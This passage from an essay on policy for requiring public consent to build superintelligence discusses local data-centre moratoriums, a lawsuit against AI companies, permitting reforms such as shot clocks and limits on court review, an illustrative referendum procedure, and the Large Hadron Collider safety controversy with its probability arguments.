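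### Local control and its critics

Data centres fit the usual description of NIMBY politics well, because the neighbours get the noise while most of the benefits go to software users worldwide. Millions of users have an interest in whether Coweta County approves its campus, but only the county's residents have a vote. A majority of residents may oppose a data centre, as in Monterey Park, and this makes refusing it more democratic locally but no fairer to people elsewhere.

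Local Progress regards the refusals as ordinary people correcting a decision that companies had tried to make for them. The evidence from Coweta partly supports this. The commissioners approved a very large project by an evidently close vote, and thousands of residents quickly demanded a say. But residents of one county can correct only what happens there, and they have no more influence than before over which models the companies train.

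Local control can suit developers. When Maine was considering its statewide pause, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objected that some communities want data centres even if others don't (Axios' *The best and worst states for AI data centers* (2026)). An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner gives the example of Applied Digital, which chose a remote site in Ellendale, North Dakota, held public meetings before building, and used surplus wind power, cutting local electricity rates by $5 million in a year. A statewide ban would have stopped that project as well as bad ones.

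This is a good argument for letting Ellendale decide whether to allow data centres there. Local control also suits the industry, which needs only some of the country's thousands of local governments to agree and can make counties compete to offer tax breaks. People whose real aim is to stop superintelligence have little reason to be satisfied with it.

Brookings argues that a pause achieves little unless officials use it to collect information, demand openness from companies and agree on safeguards with residents. Some places have done so. Mason, Michigan, lifted its 90-day moratorium after less than five weeks because it had already written new zoning rules. Edmond, Oklahoma, has extended its moratorium until June 2027, saying it needs more time to study possible rules.

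Brookings is right that moratoriums have not slowed the national buildout much, but it may underrate them as a bargaining tool. Barkin and colleagues note that Amazon and Google have begun to give up the non-disclosure agreements that kept their projects secret, and that developers now offer credits towards household electricity bills. Companies might have done some of this anyway, but a town with no power to refuse would have had much less to bargain with.

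### The suit against five AI companies

On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced AI. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

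The main such law, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A court can use it to order a company to stop, which is what the plaintiffs want, but cannot use it to award damages. Because "unfair" is broad, the plaintiffs may not need to show that the companies broke another law. But they would have to persuade a judge that developing a technology that might one day cause a catastrophe is an unfair business practice now. It would be remarkable for a judge to decide this without guidance from a legislature.

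The non-profits may also have to show that they are entitled to sue. Since California's voters tightened the law in 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. In 2023 the state's supreme court decided that an organisation can meet this test if it had to divert staff and resources to counter the practice. This could help the non-profits, though a court might think that spending money on a campaign against AI is the purpose of some of them.

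In early December the case was only three weeks old, and a dispute over whether a suit of this size may go ahead can easily take months. Even a complete victory would not amount to public consent, because a few organisations would have brought the case and a judge would have decided it, without a vote by the rest of the public. The order would bind only five companies, so their rivals, including those in China, could continue. The five might also try to move the work out of California, as a data centre developer blocked in one county tries the next, but moving is harder for a company with thousands of researchers there.

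Lawsuits that use AI leaders' warnings could discourage those leaders from speaking openly. Dario Amodei, for example, has said publicly that he is uncomfortable with how few people are making decisions about AI. If statements like that help plaintiffs win, company lawyers will tell executives to stop making them, and voters will hear less about the risks from the people who know the most about them.

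## Rules that keep a consent procedure from becoming a veto

On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which limits how far opponents can delay power lines, pipelines and other projects that need federal approval. The Senate passed it 62–33 and the House 249–176, according to *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (Joule Post, 2026). It shares two main ideas with the SPEED Act, a narrower bill that the House passed in December 2025: a 150-day limit for filing lawsuits and a rule that judges may send a faulty review back but not cancel the project. *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that business groups, fossil fuel and renewable energy companies and many unions supported BAAJA, while most House Democrats and many large environmental groups opposed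 it.

Some permitting reforms are meant to let the public take part in a decision without letting anyone delay it indefinitely. If they work, similar rules could keep a public consent requirement for superintelligence from creating a vetocracy.

### Shot clocks

A shot clock is a legal deadline by which an authority must decide on an application. In its strictest form, the application counts as approved if the authority misses the deadline. California applies this strict form to the small second homes that people build in gardens and garages, giving cities 60 days to decide on a complete application. Californian cities issued fewer than 2,000 permits for these homes in 2016 and more than 20,000 in 2022. The state also cut fees and relaxed parking rules in those years, so the shot clock accounts for only part of the increase.

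BAAJA sets deadlines for federal agencies too. Bureaucracy Times' *The Senate Permitting Bill Hands Agencies a Stopwatch, Not Staff* (2026) describes those in the version the Senate debated in November. Agencies would have 60 days to say whether an application was complete and another 60 to choose the type of review. Once the review was public, participating agencies would have 90 days to decide on the remaining permits. They could extend a deadline only if the project's sponsor agreed.

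The penalties for missing these deadlines fall on officials. If an agency is 30 days late in obeying an order to fix a delay, senior supervisors must spend half their working week on it. If it is 60 days late, its head cannot travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) points out that a staff shortage is no excuse under these rules, although a natural disaster is. The Fish and Wildlife Service, which must check projects for harm to endangered species, lost 36% of its employees between 2024 and 2026, by an environmental group's count.

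A deadline can also make reviews worse. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely than others to leave the market later for safety reasons. The agency disputed their data. A drug is not automatically approved when the FDA misses a deadline, so if Carpenter is right, pressure to meet the deadline was enough to rush some reviews.

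### By-right approval

Under by-right approval, people can fight over the standards while officials are writing them, but officials must then permit any project that meets them. In June 2025 California exempted most new housing on already built-up urban land from state environmental review, if it fits local zoning. A companion law exempted health clinics, day-care centres and some factories, among other things. Opponents of the tower at 469 Stevenson Street had used an environmental appeal to delay it by almost 18 months, and they could not bring that kind of appeal against an exempt project.

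Few buildings approved under the 2025 laws can have opened yet, so the laws' effect on housing is still unclear. An older California law gave by-right approval to some housing in cities that had fallen behind their building targets. According to the Terner Center, a housing research group at Berkeley, developers proposed more than 18,000 homes under that law between 2018 and 2021. They would presumably have built some of these anyway.

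How well the device works depends on the standards. Building codes reflect more than a century of fires and collapses, so a city can be fairly confident that a house meeting them is safe. AI developers have no such record for superintelligence.

### Page and time limits

A 2023 law set the one-year and two-year time limits on American environmental reviews. It also limited most impact statements to 150 pages and the shorter assessments to 75. Citations and appendices don't count toward the page limit, according to ICF's *New amendments to NEPA in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023*, so an agency can comply by moving material into appendices. An agency that misses the time limit has to explain why in an annual report to Congress, according to *NEPA Deadlines and Timelines Reports*, a page run by the White House's Council on Environmental Quality.

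Resources describes a sample of wind and solar projects in which about 60% finished an impact statement within two years. A third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects took longer. The median completion time for all impact statements fell by more than a year between 2019 and 2024, but the 2023 law was in force only for the end of that period, so other causes must have contributed.

Average review times can also fall because agencies avoid difficult reviews. *Why Did NEPA Peak in 2016?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that agencies completed 197 final impact statements in 2012 and 83 in 2022, although each took about as long as before. It suggests that agencies may have become choosier about what they review in order to meet deadlines. If an agency has 50 projects that take one year to review and 50 that take five, its average is three years. It can reduce the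 average to one year by turning away the slow half, but that doesn't help the people who wanted those projects.

Legal Planet's *Will the NEPA Amendments Speed Up Permitting?* (2024) argues that impact statements probably don't cause much of the delay. Agencies write few of them, and a slow one may take no longer than the project's other permits. R Street (2021), a free-market think tank, found a correlation between the time agencies spent preparing reviews and their success in court. Shortening reviews might therefore just move the delay into court, unless the law also limits what judges can do.

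### Narrower court review

The Supreme Court narrowed court review of environmental studies in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal agency had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of north-eastern Utah. A lower court overturned the approval, partly because the agency's study neglected the effects of the extra drilling and refining. The Supreme Court held that the agency did not have to study those effects because they would come from separate projects. It also told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on what a review covers and in how much detail.

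BAAJA makes that deference part of the statute and adds limits on lawsuits. Opponents used to have up to six years to sue and now have 150 days. They can sue only over issues they raised themselves during the public comment period. If they win, the agency must correct its review, but the project can go ahead in the meantime.

The law's limit on remedies probably matters more than its shorter window for filing suit, which Joule Post calls the law's sharpest change. In a memo on the bill as introduced, Bookbinder (2026), who opposed it, concedes that 150 days is more than enough for people who took part in the review, and that plaintiffs usually sue as quickly as they can. Delay makes a weak lawsuit worth bringing, and opponents now have much less chance of causing it. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster permitting, examined 387 appeals decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won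 71% of those about energy projects, but the cases still delayed the projects by 3.9 years on average. Cases that reach an appeals court tend to be the longest, so the average lawsuit probably causes a shorter delay.

Agencies lost the other 29%, but under the new law even a winning plaintiff cannot stop the project on those grounds. Bookbinder argues that this gives agencies a strong incentive to put minimal effort into reviews. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, says the duty to review will be almost impossible to enforce against an agency that acts in bad faith. Bookbinder admits that judges had already become reluctant to cancel permits over a poor study, because the agency usually reaches the same decision again.

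Critics also told Geman that the law reduces the role of Native American tribes in historic preservation reviews. The Quechan Tribe used that kind of review to stop a solar farm in 2010, and the developer's successor later found a better site. Reforms that limit the power of obstructive homeowners can also weaken groups like the Quechan.

### Europe's acceleration areas

A 2023 European Union directive requires governments to decide in advance where wind and solar farms will do little environmental harm. Each country had until February 2026 to designate at least some "renewables acceleration areas". The government assesses the environmental effects of the plan for the whole area, and the public can comment at that stage. A project that follows the plan's rules normally needs no full assessment of its own. Officials have a year to decide on such a project if it is on land, compared with two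 years for land projects outside these areas.

Germany had already introduced similar exemptions under emergency EU rules. It approved about 14 gigawatts of onshore wind power in 2024, almost twice as much as in 2023. But it had also required its states to set aside land for turbines and declared renewable energy to be in the overriding public interest, so it is hard to tell how much the exemptions contributed to the increase.

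Under the directive, an authority's failure to reply on time in an acceleration area can count as approval of an intermediate step, if national law recognises tacit approval. The final decision on the permit must always be explicit.

### One vote on a whole package

American politicians found it almost impossible to close military bases in the 1980s, because every base had defenders in Congress. Under the law used since 1990, the Defense Department proposes a list, an independent commission holds hearings and revises it, and the President accepts or rejects the whole list. The list then takes effect unless Congress votes within 45 days to reject all of it.

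Suppose a list closes 30 military bases in 30 of the 435 House districts and saves money for taxpayers everywhere. If members could amend it, each of the 30 could offer to protect a colleague's base in return for help with their own, and the list might shrink to nothing. In a single vote on the whole list, the other 405 can outvote them. Congress first tried a similar method in 1988 and didn't reject a list in any of the five rounds through 2005. In the 2005 round, the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting the list. But Congress later turned down several requests for another round, so the method doesn't help if politicians won't start it.

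A package also gives great power to the people who assemble it. If one ballot combined permission to build superintelligence with a yearly payment to every citizen, a yes vote might show only that voters wanted the payment. Switzerland guards against this by requiring each popular initiative to cover a single subject. A consent procedure should probably follow the Swiss rule, even though the American method is better at getting past local opposition.

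### When payment backfires

Compensation seems an obvious way to win over people who would lose from a project. In the earlier example, an AI system saves 250 million adults $100 each and costs translators $2 billion. Each adult would need to give up only $8 of the saving to compensate the translators in full.

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested how people respond to offers of compensation. They surveyed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering as a site for a nuclear waste repository. At first, 50.8% said they would accept the repository. When the researchers asked the same people again, this time with an offer of several thousand francs a year for each resident, support fell to 24.6%. Raising the offer made almost no difference.

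In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explain this as motivation crowding out. Many people had been willing to host the waste because they thought it was their duty as citizens, and the offer of payment made hosting it a transaction. Residents may instead have taken a large offer as a sign of great danger, but few said so when asked.

The survey question was hypothetical, and people may dislike telling an interviewer that money would change their minds. Wolfenschiessen voted for the repository in 1994, when the community was offered a large annual payment. Voters in the surrounding canton, Nidwalden, blocked the project in 1995 and again in 2002. So offering payment doesn't always lose a vote, but it's risky to assume that it will increase support.

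For superintelligence, the purpose of the payment would matter. Money to help translators retrain compensates them for a loss. A cheque to every voter from the company that wants approval looks much more like a bribe, and might lose the support of people who would have said yes for the sake of medical progress. Neither payment could compensate for a catastrophe that killed everyone.

### Deadlines and vetoes in AI policy

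The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would set a deadline for agencies to object to exemptions for AI companies. Companies could ask a White House office for temporary exemptions from federal rules. The agency responsible for a rule would have 90 days to respond, and if it didn't, the office would assume it had no objection. An exemption would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten. The expiry date would let the government reconsider, although by then a company may have built a business around the exemption.

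President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 uses a deadline differently. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) explains that the order tells the national security agencies to build a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to qualify, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release. A leaked draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. On paper, the government can test the model during that time but cannot refuse permission, because the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

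Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models anyway. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released that week. Later in June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the government (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

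This veto was the opposite of vetocracy, because one department acted within days, without a hearing, a vote or a published test that Anthropic could have checked its models against beforehand. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action the worst kind of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact, and says the administration's long feud with Anthropic probably had more to do with it than safety did. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models.

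The government then kept its rules secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, and in early November The Information reported that they were still refusing to release information about it. There may be good reasons to hide the details of a test for hacking ability, but if nobody outside the government knows the standard, nobody outside can tell whether it treats rival companies alike. Reducing the number of vetoes to one removes delay, but it also makes it much more important who holds that veto.

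### An illustrative procedure for superintelligence

The parts described above could make up a consent procedure along the following lines. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are arbitrary.

1. **Published standards.** A public agency sets out the evidence that developers must provide to show that they can control a superintelligent system. Independent scientists have a year to decide whether a developer has met the standards.
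2. **One deciding body.** If the scientists say yes, the national electorate decides by a simple majority of votes cast. No state, agency or interest group has a separate veto.
3. **One question.** The law fixes the wording in advance: should developers that meet the standards be free to build superintelligence?
4. **A deadline.** The vote takes place within a year of the scientists' decision. Anyone who wants to challenge the ballot must sue in the first 150 days, and judges can correct it but not cancel the vote.
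5. **A date for asking again.** If voters refuse, the same question returns after four years.

A public vote could be held on a set date, with a fixed question decided by a simple majority. This answers the complaint that the Statement on Superintelligence sets no procedure for measuring "strong public buy-in", although some supporters would want more than a simple majority. It also prevents a government from keeping a ban in place just by never calling the vote. A vote like this doesn't make voters better informed, but a citizens' assembly could help by writing the official voter guide, as panels of citizens in Oregon have done for state ballot measures. People could also still vote to protect jobs, as the stakeholders on Dean Ball's imagined board might.

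The United States has never held a national referendum, and a binding one would probably require a constitutional amendment. Congress could instead commit itself to a single yes-or-no vote on the electorate's behalf, as it does for base closures. Either way, people in other countries would have no say, though a disaster would affect them too.

### What silence should mean

The illustrative procedure doesn't specify what happens if the scientists miss their deadline. For a house, automatic approval makes sense. Suppose a plan for a garden cottage has a 5% chance of hiding a fault that would cost $50,000 to fix, and waiting another six months would cost the owner $9,000 in rent. The expected cost of the fault is $2,500, so approving the cottage is better than waiting.

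This reasoning assumes that the fault can be fixed. If an error could be irreversible, waiting preserves options that approval might destroy. A missed deadline may also be a warning sign, because reviewers are likely to take longest over the hardest cases. Suppose 10% of applications are dangerous, and reviewers finish 90% of the safe ones on time but only half of the dangerous ones. Of every 1,000 applications, 90 safe ones and 50 dangerous ones would be late. About 36% of automatically approved applications would then be dangerous, compared with 10% of all applications.

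American drug law once worked this way. Under a 1938 statute, a company could start selling a new medicine after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, the drug that Tegmark mentioned in his debate with Ball. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was weak. She kept telling the company that its application was incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. By late 1961 doctors in Europe and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Congress ended automatic approval that October. A busier or less stubborn reviewer might have let the drug through by not replying.

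For superintelligence, then, the ban should stay in place if the scientists reach no decision. But they could block the technology by never deciding, without having to defend a refusal, which is the problem shot clocks exist to solve. The law could make them publish their reasons for a delay and hand the case to a second panel after another year. Penalties for officials, like those in BAAJA, would keep some pressure on for a decision without approving the technology. None of these measures guarantees a decision, and "not yet" may be the right answer if the evidence is unclear.

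Repeating the vote four years after a refusal also carries a risk, because an approval may be permanent. Nobody could vote an uncontrolled superintelligence out of existence. If each vote had an independent 20% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval in five votes would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Real votes are not independent, since many of the same people take part each time, but a developer that can afford a new campaign every four years could keep trying until it won one.

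Requiring two approvals in a row would reduce that 67% to about 13%. It would also add at least four years of delay even when most people consistently wanted superintelligence built, so it makes sense only if a mistaken approval would be much worse than a mistaken refusal. An approval should also expire if nobody has used it by the next vote. That conflicts with what investors want and with BAAJA, which makes issued permits harder to revoke. Planetizen's *Final vote on BAAJA may happen this week* (2026) notes that this increases the power of whoever issues the permits. A solar developer can reasonably ask for such protection before spending hundreds of millions of dollars. An AI developer would have spent far more and would ask for the same protection, but the public would need to be able to withdraw its consent if new evidence of danger appeared during construction.

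## Fears that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth

On 10 September 2008, physicists sent the first protons around the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border near Geneva. A few critics had warned that the machine could destroy the planet, and some had asked courts to stop it. No country held a public vote on it. People who oppose requiring public consent for superintelligence can cite the collider as a case where it was right to ignore warnings of catastrophe.

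The collider belongs to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CERN's member states, then 20, each have one vote on its council, which takes most decisions by simple majority. Elected governments had therefore agreed to the collider and paid for it, much as Congress paid for the Apollo programme. Governments can also refuse such projects, as Congress did in 1993 when it cancelled, mainly because of cost rather than safety, an even larger collider in Texas on which it had spent $2 billion.

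### What people feared

Critics worried most about microscopic black holes. A black hole's gravity is so strong that nothing nearby can escape. One made in a collider would start out far smaller than an atom, but if it lasted and stayed inside the Earth, it might slowly swallow the planet.

Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary matter. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract atomic nuclei and convert them into more strange matter, until the Earth was a dense ball about 100 metres across. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who said that for this to happen, strangelets would have to exist, form fairly stable lumps, carry a negative charge and be something a collider could make. They thought most of these conditions unlikely.

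Vacuum decay would be worse still. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

### From Brookhaven to Geneva

In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) traces the controversy to a letter in the July 1999 Scientific American from a reader, Walter Wagner, who asked whether a new collider at Brookhaven, on Long Island, might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned strangelets as a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". He added that a strangelet disaster was not plausible, but newspapers reported the story anyway.

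Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists to investigate. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* found that established physics "firmly excluded" the disasters and that there was no reason to delay the machine. They calculated that RHIC was far too weak to make a black hole, and thought the same of any collider in the foreseeable future.

That last judgement held for about two years. In 2001 theorists suggested that if space has extra dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances, and the Large Hadron Collider might make a black hole every second. A CERN review in 2003 accepted the possibility but relied on Stephen Hawking's 1974 prediction that black holes evaporate, which small ones should do almost at once. Nobody has observed this evaporation, and in 2004 William Unruh, a physicist whose work had supported the prediction, co-wrote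 a paper that called it an open question. Unruh told the New York Times that physics would have to be really weird for black holes not to evaporate, but CERN still needed an argument that would work even if Hawking was wrong.

Johnson finds this history worrying because physicists kept giving confident assurances and then abandoning the reasons for them. He is right about the black hole argument of 1999, but CERN didn't abandon the argument that black holes would evaporate. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, its 2008 safety report by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, still gives evaporation as a reason not to worry, and then covers what would happen if black holes didn't evaporate.

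### The argument from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some have far more energy than anything a collider can produce. When one hits a stationary proton, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The energy left for making new particles is about √(2*Em*), where *E* is the cosmic ray's energy and *m* is the proton's mass, expressed as energy. To match the 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV) the collider was designed for, a cosmic ray needs about 100,000 TeV.

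Ellis and colleagues estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with enough energy to match the collider's collisions have struck the Earth since it formed. They expected the collider to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two largest detectors, so the equivalent of the whole experiment has already happened about 100,000 times on Earth and about a billion times on the Sun. This is very strong evidence against the collider causing vacuum decay, which would have spread from any collision that started it.

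The Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions is weaker evidence about black holes, because the Earth could have survived billions of fast ones and still be in danger from a slow one. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would keep moving at nearly the speed of light and could pass through the Earth in about a twentieth of a second. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, so their momentum largely cancels and a black hole might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

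*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) answered this objection in steps, assuming for the sake of argument that black holes do not evaporate.

1. Most of the black holes would start with an electric charge. Ordinary electrical forces would stop a charged one inside the Earth if its mass was below about 7 TeV, and inside the Sun if it was heavier. The Earth and the Sun still exist, so charged black holes must be harmless.
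2. A neutral black hole could pass through both. It would be strange for a black hole to lose its charge without also evaporating, because both processes depend on similar quantum principles, but Giddings and Mangano assume that this happens.
3. How quickly a trapped black hole would grow depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the Sun would die before the black hole had grown much.
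4. If the distance is greater, the Earth might have less time. But white dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remains of dead stars, would stop even a neutral black hole, which would then consume the star. Many such stars are more than a billion years old, so cosmic rays can't be making black holes of this kind.

The evidence from dead stars covers any distance above about 1.5 nanometres, so the last two steps overlap. Giddings and Mangano also assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside the stars.

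Only some dead stars can support the safety argument. Strong magnetic fields can sap a cosmic ray's energy before it hits, and Johnson says the argument ultimately depends on eight white dwarfs with suitable masses, ages and magnetic fields. In August 2008 the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected that black holes might behave differently in a white dwarf than in the Earth, and that very small ones might pass through the stars. He suggested raising the collider's energy gradually, though he did not predict a disaster. Giddings and Mangano replied within three weeks that he had used a formula inconsistently. According to Johnson, they never answered his point about very small black holes.

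Physicists have continued to use this kind of argument. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, apply it to a proposed 100 TeV collider.

To assess the risk from strangelets, CERN could use measurements from Brookhaven, where collisions reached about 1.6 trillion degrees. A strangelet would fall apart at a small fraction of that temperature. Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of making one to that of producing an ice cube in a furnace. They expected strangelets to be even less likely at the new collider, because the protons and neutrons needed to build them would be more thinly spread.

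### Who checked the argument

Five physicists wrote CERN's 2008 report, and Johnson says all of them worked in CERN's theory division. One was Mangano, who had also co-written the main paper the report relied on. Johnson argues that it would be a huge scandal if a drug company sold a medicine based on a safety assessment by five of its own employees.

The conclusions also became stronger at each stage of CERN's review. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", and the safety group found "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then described the group's work as proof and said it excluded any possibility of danger from black holes.

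CERN should have found more outsiders to write the report, but astronomers with no connection to CERN could still check the ages of the white dwarfs, and other physicists could check the calculations. A division of the American Physical Society and Britain's Institute of Physics both endorsed the safety report. Johnson would reply that these bodies also represent physicists, who want to see the results.

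### What the courts decided

| Court | What the applicants wanted | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss court, 2008 | An order against CERN | Dismissed, because a treaty makes CERN immune from lawsuits in Switzerland |
| European Court of Human Rights, 2008 | A temporary halt | Refused in a short email that gave no reasons |
| Federal court in Hawaii, 2008 | An American environmental review before the start | Dismissed, because the American role was too small for the court to have jurisdiction |
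| US appeals court, 2010 | Reversal of the Hawaii decision | Dismissal upheld, because the feared harm was too speculative |
| German Constitutional Court, 2010 | An order that Germany use its CERN membership to prevent operation at full power | Refused, because the applicant had not given a coherent account of how the harm could happen |

Wagner brought the Hawaii case with Luis Sancho, and neither had a lawyer. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, so even a victory would have required only an impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate concerned more than just physicists, and suggested that it should be settled through politics.

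The German judges came closest to deciding how courts should treat such claims. They held that a plaintiff who alleges an enormous disaster must still explain how it could happen, because otherwise anyone could stop any research by imagining a bad enough outcome.

### Why judges find these cases hard

Johnson wrote before the German and American appeals ended, when no court had considered the merits. He expected the usual legal tests to fail if a court did consider them.

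An American judge can order a temporary halt if the plaintiff raises serious questions and would suffer far more without the order than the defendant would with it. The end of the world outweighs any delay to an experiment, so the decision depends on whether the questions are serious. Few judges could determine that from the equations, and the hearing may come as soon as ten days after the defendant is notified of it.

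The judge would therefore turn to experts, but the criteria for expert evidence don't help much either. One is whether anyone can test the theory, and here the decisive test is the experiment the plaintiff wants to stop. Another is whether other scientists accept the theory, but the scientists best able to judge it are the ones whose work is at stake.

Cost-benefit analysis is less objective than it seems, because someone has to choose the numbers. In 2004, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner tried it for Brookhaven's collider. He valued its discoveries at $2.1 billion and put its costs at $1.7 billion. He also assumed a one in a million chance over ten years of a disaster costing $500 trillion, which added an expected cost of $500 million and produced a net loss of $100 million. Johnson changed two of the guesses, raising the value of the discoveries to $3 billion and cutting the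 value of a human life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a net gain of about $1.1 billion.

Johnson wants judges to ask how likely the scientists are to be wrong, which judges can investigate without redoing the physics. They could look at how new the theory is, whether earlier safety assurances held up, whether the laboratory discourages dissent and who pays the experts. These are sensible questions, but a judge who asked nothing else could stop a safe experiment because its defenders were arrogant. Johnson took no position on whether a court should stop the collider, and thought disaster very unlikely.

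### How much risk is acceptable

Physicists at CERN had also written about Brookhaven's collider in 1999, estimating that the chance of a strangelet disaster was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. They concluded that the machine was safe to run for 500 million years. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that over 500 million years this bound allows a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. By the same reasoning, a machine could be called safe to run for five years even if it would probably destroy the Earth in that time.

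According to Johnson, the Brookhaven review treated an upper bound of one in 5,000 on the probability of disaster as comfortable. With six billion people alive, that bound allows an expected 1.2 million deaths. The reviewers believed the real risk was far smaller, but few people outside physics would accept such a bound for an experiment with no practical purpose. Physics can help estimate the probability of a disaster, but it can't determine how large a probability is acceptable. Kent wanted society to agree on a limit in advance and experts with no stake in the experiment to help judge whether it met that limit. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he proposed that one team make the case for safety while another looks for flaws in it.

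### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the soundness of the argument. The probability that matters is:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The total chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of a flaw, which contributes 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001.

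One in a thousand is a plausible guess for the chance that a safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals estimating that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also count about 30 steps in the CERN physicists' argument about strangelets, and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to about a 0.3% chance of error overall. Even experts who know that lives are at stake make such mistakes. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield at most 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients.

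The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument fails, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues thought it would be overly bold to put this chance below 0.15% for the Large Hadron Collider without further argument, and said CERN's report should not be the final word. They may have been too pessimistic. Even if the paper on white dwarfs were mistaken, the collider could produce a dangerous black hole only if space had extra dimensions of a suitable size, and if the black hole lost its charge, grew quickly and did not evaporate.

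A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the risk. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for adding arguments that still work if the earlier ones fail. The arguments aren't fully independent, though, since the same two people wrote them all.

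The Brookhaven safety case turned out to have a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if most planets like ours had been destroyed, anyone considering the question would be living on one that had survived. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not led people to overlook a real danger. The white dwarf argument is less exposed to this problem, because people could exist on Earth even if black holes had destroyed every white dwarf.

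*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. He may have been right about the physics, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no known way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous. A complaint about the pencil would also fail in the German court, which required a coherent account of the harm. Colliders are a harder case because physicists had published theories in which colliders would produce black holes.

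### What the precedent supports

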